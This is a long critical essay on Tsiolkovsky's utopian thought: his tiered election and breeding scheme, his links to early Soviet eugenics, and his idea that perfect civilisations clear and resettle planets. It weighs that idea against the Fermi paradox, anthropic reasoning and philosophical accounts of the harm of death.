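Tsiolkovsky's first plan for improving humanity, introduced in the booklet *Grief and Genius* (1916), relied on elections. In his autobiography, he described the booklet's subject as the advantages of communes. In the preface to *The Social Organisation of Humanity* (1928), he says that the booklet had already set out the essence of his social order, an ideal that society would always approach and never reach.

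"The Ideal Order of Life" develops the scheme with numbers. Tsiolkovsky begins with the Sun, which gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. It makes no sense, he says, for people to fight over scraps of land when they could capture this energy. But only geniuses could work out how to do it, so the first task is to find them. No one person could examine the whole of humanity, and he therefore leaves the search to everybody:

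1. The world's 1.6 billion people divide into communities of about 167, small enough for the members to know one another.
2. Each community elects six people of either sex for qualities such as justice, intelligence, kindness, health and practical skill.
3. Three of the six stay to govern the community. The other three go to live with people elected elsewhere, in a community of the second level. The two groups regularly change places.
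4. When the members of the second-level communities have come to know one another, they elect six of their own in the same way, and three of these go on to the third level.
5. This continues until there is one community of the fifth level. It chooses three leaders, of whom one governs, one is more of a scholar and one is more of a practical organiser.

| Level | Communities | Members in all | Share of humanity |
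|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 9.6 million | 1.6 billion | everyone |
| Second | 170,000 | 28.8 million | one person in 56 |
| Third | 3,100 | 510,000 | one in about 3,100 |
| Fourth | 54 | 9,300 | one in about 172,000 |
| Highest | 1 | 168 | one in about 9.5 million |

Existing governments would remain until the highest community was ready to replace them. Tsiolkovsky thought this might take five years, or only five months if each level needed a month to settle. In later essays he extended the hierarchy beyond the Earth, up to rulers of solar systems and galaxies.

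Tsiolkovsky proposed safeguards against the ways such a system could go wrong. At the lowest level the vote should be secret, because people depend on one another. Voters drop black or white balls into a box, and each ball rings a bell so that everyone can hear if somebody puts in two. For larger communities he suggests wiring a thousand seats to a single electric needle, which would let them vote on a thousand candidates in about a quarter of an hour. Elected people return regularly to govern those who chose them, so voters should soon recognize a flatterer or a hypocrite. A higher community may expel a member only by sending him back to the community below, and if that community elects him again, the higher one must accept him. He calls this rule "terribly important", since without it the upper levels could drive out anyone who disagreed with them and become a despotism.

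### From elections to births

The ladder is also a breeding scheme. People marry only within their own level, or perhaps the next one, "to improve the breeds" through heredity. Affection is enough for a marriage, but a couple may have children only with the community's permission. In the lowest communities the elected judge also authorises marriages, which gives one neighbour a great deal of power over other people's families. To keep the levels from becoming castes, the grown children of elected people have to start at the bottom and rise by their own merits.

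Marrying like with like makes exceptional children more common, but it does not by itself raise the average. The average rises only if the best people have more children than the rest, as Tsiolkovsky intended. In another essay on the same theme, he writes that as the Earth fills up, selection will become stricter, the best will multiply faster, and the "laggards" will finally disappear for their own good, because their matter will take perfect forms.

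This would be slow if it worked through ordinary families. Everyone above the lowest level makes up only about 1.8% of humanity. Suppose these people average two standard deviations above the mean on some partly inherited quality (better than about 98% of the population) and have three times as many children as everybody else. They would produce about 5.2% of the next generation. The average parent would be only 0.07 standard deviations better than the average person, and if half of such an advantage is inherited, the population would gain 0.035 standard deviations per generation. An improvement of one standard deviation would take about 29 generations, or more than seven hundred years. Stricter limits on everyone else's children would speed it up but would also leave far more people childless.

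This assumes that the voters pick the right people. Tsiolkovsky asks whether the first leaders would be geniuses and answers, "Of course not!" He expects mistakes at every level but thinks that frequent elections will correct them, since most outstanding people will get a trial in office. Adding levels makes the groups smaller, so their members can judge one another better, but it also creates more chances for a genius to be overlooked. A genius needs four promotions to reach the top. If each community recognises him 80% of the time, his chance of getting there on the first attempt is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If each recognises him 50% of the time, his chance is about 6%.

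### A ranking in which the greatest lose

Seventeen years later, Tsiolkovsky was even more pessimistic. "Evaluation of people" (1934) sorts outstanding people into nine ranks, with history as the only guide. A few people love the greatest, such as Giordano Bruno, but many hate them, most are indifferent, and the powerful kill them. People in the second rank are persecuted but die a natural death, and those in the third are forgotten, like Gregor Mendel, the founder of genetics. The fourth rank win some fame at the end of their lives, the fifth in middle age, and the sixth in youth. Conquerors and monarchs come seventh, people who do modest, useful work come eighth, and "soap-bubbles" who outlive their reputations come ninth.

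Within the first six ranks, then, Tsiolkovsky valued people less the sooner they succeeded. Someone whom most people ignore and many hate is unlikely to come in the top six of 167, and would have to be elected at the lowest level before any better judges could consider him. The elections would probably favour the sixth and eighth ranks. Since those elected are also supposed to have more influence on the next generation, society would breed from the people Tsiolkovsky valued less.

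Tsiolkovsky could reply that the ranking describes a problem the elections would solve. The people who condemned Bruno were inquisitors, not villagers who had lived with him for years. In a society that looked for talent and gave it a home and free time, fewer great people would die in obscurity. This defence is reasonable for people whose gifts their neighbours can see, but much weaker for those whose work almost nobody can understand. Tsiolkovsky had conceded in 1917 that the results of talent sometimes take a long time to appear and need experts to judge them.

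Mendel's life is a good test, because he lived in a small community that held elections. In 1868, two years after he published his experiments on peas, the friars of his monastery in Brno elected him abbot, which left him little time for research. They recognised his ability but not the importance of his discovery, which biologists understood only in 1900, sixteen years after his death. The people of Kaluga, who knew Tsiolkovsky as the local eccentric, might also have failed to recognise the importance of his work.

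The ranking also raises a doubt about breeding. If the greatest people usually leave no children, yet great people keep appearing, they must come from ordinary families. More might appear if the greatest had children, but the easiest way to get more geniuses may be to stop killing and starving the ones who are born anyway.

Tsiolkovsky did not draw this conclusion. In May 1935, he was still predicting that humanity would live under a president "scientifically chosen" by society as the best of all people in body and mind. He does not say how this scientific choice would be made, or whether people would still vote.

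### Children without sex

By 1925 Tsiolkovsky also hoped that people would reproduce without sex. According to Hagemeister, he wanted to replace sex with artificial fertilisation or parthenogenesis, in which an egg develops without being fertilised. He interpreted the virgin birth of Jesus as an ideal of the future woman, who would have children but no animal passions.

Parthenogenesis would make the selection of couples pointless, since it never combines the qualities of two parents. It also doesn't occur naturally in mammals, which need some genes that work only when inherited from the father. Artificial insemination would remove the main limit on Tsiolkovsky's breeding scheme, because one man could have thousands of children. In "The Animal of Space", Tsiolkovsky says that the qualities of a planet's elected ruler gradually spread through its whole population. He does not explain how,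 but artificial insemination would be the obvious way.

### The Russian eugenicists

Russian geneticists were discussing similar ideas at the time, as the historian Mark Adams describes in "Eugenics in Russia, 1900–1940" (1990). Nikolai Koltsov, who ran an institute of experimental biology in Moscow, founded the Russian Eugenics Society there in 1920, and Yuri Filipchenko opened a Bureau of Eugenics in Petrograd the following year. They mostly did research. Filipchenko sent the city's scholars and scientists questionnaires about their families, and Koltsov collected the pedigrees of gifted people who had risen from humble backgrounds. Like Tsiolkovsky, they wanted to find talented people and worried that such people were leaving too few descendants, but they studied family trees to find them, whereas he relied on the judgment of neighbours.

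They were also less willing to use force than Tsiolkovsky, who had proposed compulsory operations in 1920. Mikhail Volotskoi, the Society's secretary, argued for sterilisation in 1923, but Filipchenko and most of his colleagues rejected it.

The closest parallel is a 1929 paper by the geneticist Alexander Serebrovsky, who wanted a eugenics fit for socialism. He argued that society should separate love, a private matter, from having children, a public one. Women would volunteer for artificial insemination with the sperm of outstanding men, each of whom might father a thousand or even ten thousand children. Tsiolkovsky had made the same distinction between marriage and childbearing in 1917, but he hoped that perfect beings would have no passions, while Serebrovsky was content to let people keep theirs.

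There is no known evidence that Tsiolkovsky had contact with these men or that either side influenced the other. Hagemeister, who traces his sources in detail, does not mention the eugenicists. The dates show that Tsiolkovsky did not get his basic ideas from them, since *Grief and Genius* came out four years before the Society existed, and he was recommending artificial fertilisation four years before Serebrovsky's paper. He had also missed a chance to join academic life in Moscow. According to A. N. Maslov's introduction to a collection of Tsiolkovsky's social writings, the new Academy of Social Sciences accepted him as an associate in August 1918 and urged him to move to the city, where he could use its libraries and read the utopian socialists. He stayed in Kaluga, replied that his main source was exact science, and lost his place the next summer.

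An older Russian source is also unlikely. Krementsov's *With and Without Galton* traces the history of a book on human perfection and degeneration that the physician Vasilii Florinskii published in 1866. It seems to have gone unread for sixty years, until Volotskoi found it and had it reprinted in 1926. Hagemeister instead suggests, only as a "maybe", the philosopher Aleksei Kozlov (1831–1901), a panpsychist who advocated improving the human breed and thought mediocre people might serve as "manure" for great ones.

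Tsiolkovsky could easily have picked up eugenic ideas from newspapers and popular science without recording it. In the preface to "The Plant of the Future" (1929), he explains that he often leaves out his sources because names, opinions and dates would make his booklets longer and confuse the reader.

The movement did not last long. In 1930 the poet Demyan Bedny ridiculed Serebrovsky's plan in verse in the government newspaper *Izvestia*. The Society closed that year as Stalin's regime brought science under party control, and official writers began to denounce eugenics as a bourgeois doctrine. Filipchenko also died that year. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, who was working in Moscow, tried to revive the insemination plan in a letter to Stalin in May 1936, eight months after Tsiolkovsky's death, but Stalin disliked it. In 1938 the authorities shot Solomon Levit, who had led Soviet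 research in medical genetics. Koltsov lost the directorship of his institute in 1939 after newspapers attacked his old articles on eugenics.

Tsiolkovsky escaped all this. In 1932, two years after the Society closed, the state awarded him the Order of the Red Banner of Labour for his work on rockets. His 1934 essays on who should have children stayed among his papers.

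## Advanced civilisations that clear and resettle planets

Tsiolkovsky believed that older civilisations had already eliminated imperfect life from most of the universe, as he wanted people to do on Earth. Without them his cosmos would be grim, since he also held that life starts by itself on every suitable planet and then suffers for millions of years.

### From one planet to the next

Tsiolkovsky gives the fullest account in *Scientific Ethics*. Planets formed at different times, and some had better conditions than others, so the inhabitants of a few reached perfection first. These "firstborn" looked back on thousands of years of suffering and madness and asked why anyone else should have to go through it. They overcame their planet's gravity, took control of their sun's energy and became masters of their own planetary system, where they could replace any rudimentary life with their own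 people. Then they reached other suns. On some planets they found only bacteria and slugs, and on others life had evolved as far as reptiles. They eliminated this life and settled the planets themselves.

In 1935 Tsiolkovsky added that mature beings can breed millions of times faster than humans when they want to, and that a voyage to another sun takes them thousands of years, but they live for thousands of years. He then asked whether clearing and resettling planets is cruel. He answered that the animals would otherwise go on destroying one another for millions of years, as they still do on Earth, whereas the visitors can end the suffering within a few years or even days.

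Tsiolkovsky's other assumptions make the distances less of a problem. In *The Will of the Universe*, he takes the known universe to be 100 million light years across. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in a billion years, and he expected the Earth and the Sun to last about a thousand times longer.

In the same booklet he compares the settlers to a gardener who weeds his plot and plants useful vegetables. He repeats the comparison in 1930 and adds that this work is the chief activity of perfect beings, "their main morality". Hagemeister hears the language of totalitarian utopias in these gardening metaphors. The comparison also obscures the main difficulty. Eliminating a planet full of reptiles raises the question of cruelty, whereas pulling up a weed does not, because on Tsiolkovsky's own view a weed feels almost nothing.

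On its own planet, the leading species only prevents imperfect creatures from having offspring, but on other planets, Tsiolkovsky writes, it "destroyed" the life it found. He had said in *The Living Universe* that such creatures die naturally, without offspring, so he may sometimes have meant the same thing by "destroyed". But some tortoises live for more than a century and could not die out within days just by having no offspring, so in 1935 he must have meant killing. Whether or not a painless death wrongs an animal, this breaks the rule he had set for people a year earlier, that animals have a right not to die violently. He never explains why beings far more powerful than us should be less patient with animals than he asks us to be.

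### The argument from newborn babies

Since nobody on Earth has seen a perfect civilisation, Tsiolkovsky needed some other reason to think that they are common. In *Scientific Ethics* he argues from age. If one baby is born every second, then at any moment there is one baby less than a second old, 60 less than a minute old, 3,600 less than an hour old and about 31 million less than a year old. The very young are always a small minority, and he thinks the same must be true of planets. Humanity's recorded history has lasted 10,000 years, which he calls a hundred-millionth of the time still ahead of it. He says this is like one second of a human life. (A hundred-millionth of 70 years is really about 22 seconds, but that hardly matters.)

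If planets form at a steady rate and each lasts *L* years, the share in a stage that lasts *a* years is *a*/*L*. With Tsiolkovsky's figures of *a* = 10⁴ and *L* = 10¹², only one planet in 100 million has a civilisation as young as ours.

However, suffering began long before recorded history, since vertebrates have existed for about 500 million years. On his timescale, that gives 5 × 10⁸ / 10¹², or one planet in 2,000. If a planet lasts only about 10 billion years, roughly the lifetime of a star like the Sun, the figure is one in 20. So the argument from babies may show that young civilisations are rare, but not that suffering is rare.

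Tsiolkovsky seems to have noticed this by 1935. He goes through the ages of the planets again and now concludes that tormented life is as common as perfect life, which he finds "not altogether comforting". He then rejects this conclusion, arguing that the advanced planets clear the others. His universe is therefore happy much more because of this clearing than because of the passage of time.

The universe is also much younger than Tsiolkovsky thought. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver estimated in 2001 that Earth-like planets are on average about 1.8 billion years older than the Earth. If life is common, we probably have older neighbours, but they have had far less than a trillion years to clear and resettle planets.

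### A thousand nurseries or a million

In *The Will of the Universe* Tsiolkovsky multiplies a billion solar systems in the Milky Way by a million galaxies to get his million billion (10¹⁵), and he gives each at least one planet fit for life. He says in the preface to *Scientific Ethics* that one could deny life on 10, 50 or even 90% of the suitable planets, but it is unthinkable to deny it on all of them. But if the probability of life starting on a suitable planet is 10⁻²⁰, the Earth is very likely the only inhabited one among his 10¹⁵. Our own existence doesn't rule out a probability that low.

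Tsiolkovsky says the perfect beings leave a tiny share of planets to develop by themselves, and he calls these planets "nurseries of reason". In one passage of *Scientific Ethics* they make up a *billionth* of all planets, and in another they are *milliards* of times fewer than the perfect ones. A *milliard* is always 10⁹, but a Russian *billion* could be either 10⁹ or 10¹², so the first figure is ambiguous.

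Tsiolkovsky usually seems to have meant 10¹² by "billion". In "The Dominion of Life and Reason", an August 1932 essay, he writes "a thousand billions" and adds 10¹⁵ in brackets. In *The Will of the Universe* he gives 3²⁷ (about 7.6 × 10¹²) as more than 7.5 billions. So he has about a thousand nurseries in one passage and about a million in the other, but English translations tend to print "billion" for both words. The larger number is fairer for testing his theory because it makes our own situation less exceptional.

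### Why the perfect spare some planets

In the 1932 essay Tsiolkovsky asks why anyone has allowed the Earth, "this hell", to remain. Perhaps perfect beings have forgotten it, cannot reach it, or need it for something. He asks whether it is high time to destroy this "stinking world" and replace it with a purer culture from elsewhere. He calls this a difficult question and suggests several answers. Life in some parts of the universe may be going backwards and need new blood. The perfect beings may value the original forms of life that a planet like ours could produce. They may even have already chosen certain geniuses and be sparing everyone else for the geniuses' sake.

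By 1935 Tsiolkovsky had concluded that new blood was needed. He thought that some perfect populations decline, and that a young planet may eventually produce something better than the old ones, which may be ahead only because they started earlier. He compared such young planets to flowers worth keeping until they bear seeds and fruit.

It is odd that perfect beings would need this, since they already leave any defective individual without offspring. If that practice works, they should not decline, and if it doesn't, the perfection of the universe is less secure than Tsiolkovsky says.

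According to *Scientific Ethics*, the other moral task of the perfect is to keep the number of nurseries down, support them, and correct their mistakes, sometimes openly and sometimes in secret. If this fails and they foresee nothing but suffering, they painlessly destroy all life on the planet. Tsiolkovsky compares them to a naturalist who destroys his failed attempts to breed a better plant or animal and begins again, and to a writer who tears up a manuscript he is unhappy with.

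The perfect must correctly judge how a nursery planet will turn out, which is difficult. Unless they can predict what it will produce, they will sometimes destroy a planet that would have turned out well, but if they can predict this, it isn't clear why they need to let the planet suffer to find out. An inspector who visited the Earth 100 million years ago would have seen dinosaurs eating one another and little sign that the planet would one day produce scientists.

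Tsiolkovsky was more reassuring in 1928, when "Unknown Intelligent Forces" compared the cosmos to a mother who lets her infant bump or burn himself slightly, so that he learns to be careful, but will not let him drown or fall off a roof. He said the Earth had some independence so that it could gain experience, "only not for ruin". But in 1932 he thought that perfect beings might not have finally decided whether to keep the Earth. If they decided against it, he wrote, they would "liquidate" its population without suffering and for its own benefit, although they might leave some people. He did not say whether they would kill the others or only stop them from having children.

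### The rulers who decide

Tsiolkovsky gives the perfect a government that extends the elections he envisaged for Earth. Each planet elects a president, and so does each solar system, where most of the inhabitants live in artificial dwellings around the sun. Above them are the presidents of groups of suns and of galaxies, and perhaps one for the whole known universe. The government's work includes finding room for surplus population and moving people away from a sun before it explodes.

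In "Creatures higher than a Man", Tsiolkovsky considers the objection that light needs 200 million years to cross the known universe, so instructions from the highest rulers would always arrive too late. He replies that what is a long time for us may be nothing to others, and that some unknown medium may carry energy millions of times faster than the ether carries light. Modern physics rules out such faster-than-light transfer. He also says that the higher a ruler stands, the more rarely he interferes.

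That would leave most decisions about nurseries to local rulers, whom the inhabitants did not elect. In Tsiolkovsky's scheme for the Earth, people expelled from a higher community can return if their neighbours re-elect them, but a nursery planet has no such protection.

### The silent sky

If the universe is full of powerful beings, we might expect to have noticed them. In a lunchtime conversation in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi famously asked where everybody was. Finney, Lytkin and Finney (2000) point out in *Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence* that Tsiolkovsky had anticipated both the question and some of the answers that scientists gave in the 1970s.

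Tsiolkovsky (1933), in *Planets are inhabited by living creatures*, replies to people who say that aliens would have visited us. He says that the inhabitants of Australia and America waited many thousands of years before they saw a European, and our turn may come too. Aliens may also have sent signs that our instruments are too weak to detect. He thinks that news of aliens could set off massacres like that of St Bartholomew's night, when Catholics in Paris killed thousands of Protestants in 1572. People who kill their own brothers might also treat the visitors as rivals for the Earth and destroy themselves in a hopeless fight. He says that we do not visit wolves, venomous snakes or gorillas but only kill them, and that perfect beings do not want to do the same to us.

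The European example is unfortunate, because the arrival of Europeans was a catastrophe for most of the people they visited. Tsiolkovsky's claim that the perfect avoid us because they don't want to kill us is also strange, since by his account they kill the inhabitants of nearly every planet where they find life. He needs the nursery theory to explain why they treat the Earth differently.

Forty years later, the astrophysicist John Ball made a similar proposal in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), suggesting that intelligent life may be almost everywhere but has set us aside in a wilderness area or zoo. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015) quotes his prediction that we shall never find these beings, because they do not want to be found and have the technology to prevent it. In 1977 Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris gave a reason even closer to Tsiolkovsky's. They argued that an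 advanced civilisation might avoid contact until we had developed further, because with earlier contact we would absorb its knowledge and never contribute anything new.

A common objection to the zoo hypothesis is that a single disobedient civilisation could reveal that aliens exist. Tsiolkovsky can answer this better than Ball can, because the civilisations he describes share a government. But the comparison with a zoo fits his view less well in another respect, since zoos normally keep animals that disappoint their keepers, while his civilisations eliminate life they consider imperfect.

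A worse problem for Tsiolkovsky is that we see many ordinary stars. In "Creatures higher than a Man" he says that mature populations can use all the energy their sun gives out. The physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out in 1960 that such a civilisation would have to give off waste heat, which we could detect as infrared light. If nearly every sun had one, we should see very few ordinary stars. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues searched satellite data on about 100,000 galaxies and found none that was clearly turning most of its starlight into heat in this way.

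Tsiolkovsky could say that the perfect hide this from us too, or that they use much less energy than they could. The second answer is more plausible, but it conflicts with his view that the suns' energy should not be wasted, since almost all of it appears to be.

### Letters in the clouds

Tsiolkovsky thought that the perfect had sometimes communicated with humans. In *Scientific Ethics* he says that something happened to him on 31 May 1928 that changed his mind about whether they intervene in human affairs, and that he had experienced something similar about forty years earlier. Hagemeister says he claimed to have seen such signs "several times", but *Scientific Ethics* mentions only these two occasions. Tsiolkovsky refers readers to his booklet *The Will of the Universe* for a description, but there he says only that he has twice witnessed such phenomena.

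In a note that biographers often quote, Tsiolkovsky describes standing on his balcony one evening and seeing clouds near the horizon form three letters. They made no sense as Russian, but as Latin letters they read "rAy", which sounds like the Russian word for paradise. He took this as confirmation from the sky that our suffering ends when we die, as he had argued in *Monism*.

Before this, he had put all such stories down to causes like ignorance, conjuring tricks, illness, vivid dreams and lies. Afterwards he still thought these causes explained more than 99% of them. He argued that if he had seen something real, other honest people might have too, and that science depends on trusting our senses.

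Tsiolkovsky probably did see clouds that looked like letters, but we can doubt that they were a message. He had looked at the sky for seventy years, and he found a meaning only by changing alphabets and overlooking the odd capital letter. Anyone that flexible will occasionally find a word in the clouds by chance. He was also unsure who had sent it. In *The Will of the Universe* he suggests beings of much thinner matter, left over from an earlier age of the universe, but elsewhere he says it is simpler to suppose that beings like us are responsible.

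The idea of clearing planets already appears in *The Living Universe*, so Tsiolkovsky did not get it from the sign. But the sign made his theory harder to test. If perfect beings usually hide and sometimes show themselves, neither an empty sky nor a strange cloud is strong evidence against it.

### Why a good universe contains suffering

The nurseries also explain why there is suffering in a cosmos that Tsiolkovsky considered kind and rational. He says the suffering is real, but there is hardly any of it. In *The Will of the Universe* he asks whether you would call your life unhappy because of one second of agony. One second is about one part in 2.2 billion of a 70-year life, close to the share of nurseries if there are a million of them. In 1935 he compared the suffering in the universe to a speck of dust on a field of snow.

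Leibniz had said something similar in his *Theodicy* (1710). He thought the universe might contain countless inhabited worlds, and that all the evils we know of might be almost nothing compared with the good elsewhere. The usual objection is that this does not help the people who suffer, because somebody else gets the good. Tsiolkovsky's answer is that every atom lives through countless lives, most of them blissful, so the one who suffers now will be compensated later. This depends on his claim that the same subject lives all these lives.

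Tsiolkovsky also had to explain why the perfect do not do more to help us. In *The Will of the Universe* he imagines that they had stopped the war of 1914. Many people would have escaped suffering and death, but he says humanity is so crude that only such suffering could make it hate war. The outbreak of another world war in 1939, eleven years after the 1928 work, made this less plausible. The argument also doesn't explain why the perfect let animals suffer for hundreds of millions of years, since that suffering didn't teach animals to hate war. The perfect could presumably have made animals' deaths less painful without harming human development.

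If renewing the perfect requires suffering in the nurseries, Tsiolkovsky has relaxed his principle that there must be no suffering anywhere. He says in *Scientific Ethics* that "some share" of it is unavoidable, but the perfect could avoid it by clearing the remaining million planets. They choose not to because they expect something valuable in return. A classical utilitarian could approve of this trade-off, but someone who thinks nothing can outweigh suffering could not. It might be consistent with self-love, since an atom's chance of landing in a nursery is small and the renewal may improve its many other lives.

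### The improbability of being here

If only one inhabited planet in a billion is a nursery, it is surprising that we live on one. This is a reason to doubt Tsiolkovsky's theory, and we can make that reason more precise with Bayes's rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

Let *T* be his theory and *R* the rival that he considered and rejected in 1935, on which nobody clears planets and half of them still suffer. Let *E* be the fact that we find ourselves on a suffering planet. Then

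P(*T* | *E*) / P(*R* | *E*) = [P(*T*) / P(*R*)] × [P(*E* | *T*) / P(*E* | *R*)].

If we are equally likely to be on any inhabited planet, P(*E* | *T*) is 10⁻⁹ and P(*E* | *R*) is 1/2. If you start out thinking that *T* is a thousand times more probable than *R*, your new odds of *T* to *R* are 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, which makes *R* 500,000 times more probable than *T*.

It may be better to count people than planets. Tsiolkovsky says the population around a mature sun is a billion times larger than the Earth's, so perfect beings are an even larger majority than perfect planets. The table compares three theories, all with 10¹⁵ inhabited planets.

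| Theory | Suffering planets | Share of planets | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T*: the perfect have cleared all but a few planets | 10⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| *R*: half the planets are perfect, and nobody clears the rest | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1/2 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| *N*: no civilisation has got much further than ours | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 |

If we count people, *R* still beats *T* by about a billion to one, but *N* beats *R* by a similar factor. The physicist Ken Olum raised a more general form of this problem in 2004. If even a small proportion of civilisations spread across their galaxies, most people should belong to a civilisation that has done so, but we don't. Olum thought there must be a serious mistake in either our picture of the universe or this way of reasoning.

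Tsiolkovsky's defender could point out that somebody has to live on the nurseries, and that whoever does will find it surprising. In the same way, a lottery winner shouldn't conclude that there was no lottery. This is true, but if the winner doesn't know whether one ticket in a billion won or every second ticket did, her win is strong evidence that every second ticket did.

Another defence is that we should not compare ourselves with perfect beings. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that you should reason as if you were a random member of some "reference class" of observers, and that your conclusions can depend heavily on whom you include. Perfect beings already know they are perfect. If the class contains only those who still wonder whether the universe is good, then on Tsiolkovsky's theory they all live in nurseries, and it is no surprise that we do. But if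 we can draw the class as narrowly as we like, we can protect almost any theory from contrary evidence. Someone could claim that nearly all astronomers in the universe measure a different temperature for empty space, and then leave them out of the class because their results differ from ours.

James Hartle and Mark Srednicki reject the assumption that we are typical. In "Are We Typical?" (2007), they imagine a theory on which intelligent beings on Jupiter greatly outnumber us, and argue that it would be absurd to reject the theory just because we are human rather than Jovian. On their view, we should ask only how likely it is that someone has our evidence, and *T* and *R* both make that practically certain. This is the best defence of Tsiolkovsky, but it makes theories of a large enough universe hard to test, because somebody in such a universe will have almost any given piece of evidence.

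Other philosophers accept the "self-indication assumption", which says that we should favour theories on which more observers are in our position. This helps Tsiolkovsky against the view that the Earth is the only inhabited planet, because his theory includes a million planets like it. It does not help him against *R*, which has 500 million times as many suffering planets as *T*. Critics object that the assumption would let us conclude that the universe is enormous without observing it.

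Tsiolkovsky could also appeal to his claim that gravity ties our atoms to the Earth for billions of years. An atom that is already part of the Earth could hardly have been alive anywhere else by now. But only about a billionth of planetary matter is in a nursery to begin with, so this would only replace one surprising fact, that we are alive here, with another, that our atoms are here.

Tsiolkovsky could not easily refuse to compare himself with perfect beings. He consoles his readers by telling them that they will live again as perfect beings, because nearly every life in the universe is perfect. If those lives are ours enough to look forward to, it is hard to see why we should leave them out when we ask how likely we were to be living our present life.

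## Whether a painless end does any harm

In his essay of May 1935, Tsiolkovsky denied that clearing planets is cruel, on the grounds that it quickly ends suffering that would otherwise last for millions of years. If the facts are as he supposed, clearing planets does reduce suffering. But a hospital could also reduce suffering by killing its patients in their sleep, and most people would think this wronged the patients even if they felt nothing.

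To answer the charge, he needs the further premise that a being who dies without pain loses nothing. He rarely argued for it directly, because he thought that nobody really dies. (Even the painlessness may have been only an aim. In the English text, the visitors destroy primitive life "as much as possible without suffering".)

### What death takes away

Epicurus argued that death can't hurt us, because while we exist it has not come, and once it comes we no longer exist. Thomas Nagel gave what has become the standard reply in *Death* (1970). He agrees that being dead is not bad in itself, but argues that death is bad because it deprives us of the good life we would otherwise have had, a view known as the deprivation account.

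Nagel describes an intelligent man who suffers a brain injury that leaves him with the mental condition of a contented baby. A custodian satisfies the few desires he has left, and he doesn't mind his condition. We still think something terrible has happened to him, because of what he was and what he could have become. In *Love for Oneself*, Tsiolkovsky called organisms happy if they do not suffer, and by that standard the injury did the man no harm.

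Nagel thinks that if doctors could freeze people and revive them after 300 years, the interval would not in itself be a misfortune, because life would carry on afterwards. Tsiolkovsky thought the same about the millions of years an atom waits between lives. But Nagel's patient wakes up as the same person. Nagel also sets aside the question of whether we are immortal, so his account does not refute Tsiolkovsky. It explains what we lose in a painless death if no atom carries us into another life.

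Tsiolkovsky's one reply that does not depend on atoms is that we have little to lose. In "Science and Faith" (1917), he asks whether anyone really wants our petty, animal life, with its memories of grief and remorse, to continue. He thinks its continuation would be pleasant only for the righteous, who are few, and says he does not understand why people cling to it so greedily. He suggests that they may want to see their dead wives, husbands and children again, or may be unable to imagine anything better.

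The first of these guesses counts against him. A widower who longs to see his wife again would not get what he wants by becoming a perfect, happy being who has never heard of her. Much of what people value in their lives is particular in this way, and death would deprive them of it even if their next lives were better.

Tsiolkovsky could strengthen his argument by accepting the deprivation account and applying it to animals. If death is bad only because it prevents a good future, it is not bad for a creature whose future would be miserable. *On the Deprivation Account of the Evil of Death* similarly argues that the account lets us judge some deaths as lesser evils. A newly hatched turtle that a crab would eat in ten minutes loses at most ten minutes of life by dying now. Jeff McMahan adds in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that a lost future matters less to a creature with few memories or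 plans connecting it to that future. A lizard may therefore lose less than a person, even if both had the same number of good years ahead.

But this defence covers only animals with bad futures, and it is hard to tell which those are. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, reports two experts' ratings of the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. The economist Bailey Norwood gave beef cattle 6, and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields gave them 2. They gave caged hens −8 and −7 respectively, but Norwood gave chickens raised for meat 3 and Shields gave them −8. If two experts can differ by 11 points on a 20-point scale about a familiar bird, visitors to an unfamiliar planet would struggle to judge every species on it within a few days.

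Tsiolkovsky's usual method on Earth, preventing births, is much easier to defend on the deprivation account. Nagel points out that Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for Beethoven or for the world, but it was no misfortune for the children he never had, since someone has to exist to lose anything. Likewise, if the last wolves live out their lives in comfort and have no cubs, the harm, if there is any, is to the wolves who wanted to mate and raise young. So the gradual disappearance of a species need not deprive any animal of its life, but the rapid clearing Tsiolkovsky described in 1935 would deprive all of them.

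### A better successor

Perhaps killing a creature is no loss overall if an equally happy one takes its place. Peter Singer discussed this claim, that lives are replaceable, in *Practical Ethics* (1979) and accepted it for animals that are not aware of themselves as existing over time. He did not accept it for self-aware beings, because they want to go on living, and creating a new being with satisfied desires does not make up for thwarting that desire.

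Critics thought Singer had conceded too much even about animals. In 1979 Michael Lockwood imagined a company called Disposapup, which supplies families with puppies, painlessly kills the dogs when the families go on holiday, and delivers new ones afterwards. The number of happy dogs stays the same, but most people find the service repellent. Tom Regan objected in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that utilitarians treat animals as cups, valuing them only for the pleasure they contain.

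Tsiolkovsky went much further than Singer by applying replacement to rational beings. "Space, Time, Darkness and Inanimate Matter Cannot Extinguish Life" (1921) describes perfect populations that have begun to degenerate. Perfect beings from other planets painlessly "liquidate" them as soon as possible, before they do much harm, and spare only those who are still perfect or nearly so. The victims would presumably be far more intelligent than we are, with plans that might extend over centuries, so on Singer's view they would be among the least replaceable beings in the universe.

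If Tsiolkovsky was right about atoms, though, nobody is replaced. In his view an animal really is something like a cup, but what matters is the atom that experiences life as part of it. When perfect beings clear a planet, all the atoms of the creatures they kill eventually become part of better bodies. This may take a few million years, but the atoms don't experience the wait.

This fully answers the objection about replacement, but only if the atoms themselves feel. If a living brain feels, rather than the matter in it, then the being that feels dies when the brain is destroyed, and the better life that follows belongs to someone else. Whoever replaces it is then in the same position as Disposapup.

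### One person's loss and another's gain

Most of us will put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning to society and accept a loss to one person for the sake of larger gains to others. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls objected that this ignores the distinction between persons. The dental patient benefits from his own suffering, but when we sacrifice one person for others, the benefit goes to them. Robert Nozick made the point more sharply in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), writing that the person we sacrifice gets nothing in return that outweighs his loss, and that his is the only life he has.

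Tsiolkovsky denies both claims. He holds that the victim gets a greater good in return and has infinitely many lives. The universe as a whole is then like the patient at the dentist's, because every atom that suffers on a young planet will also enjoy life on the mature ones. Few other moral theories could answer Nozick so directly, but the answer again depends on the claim that the same subject lives all these lives.

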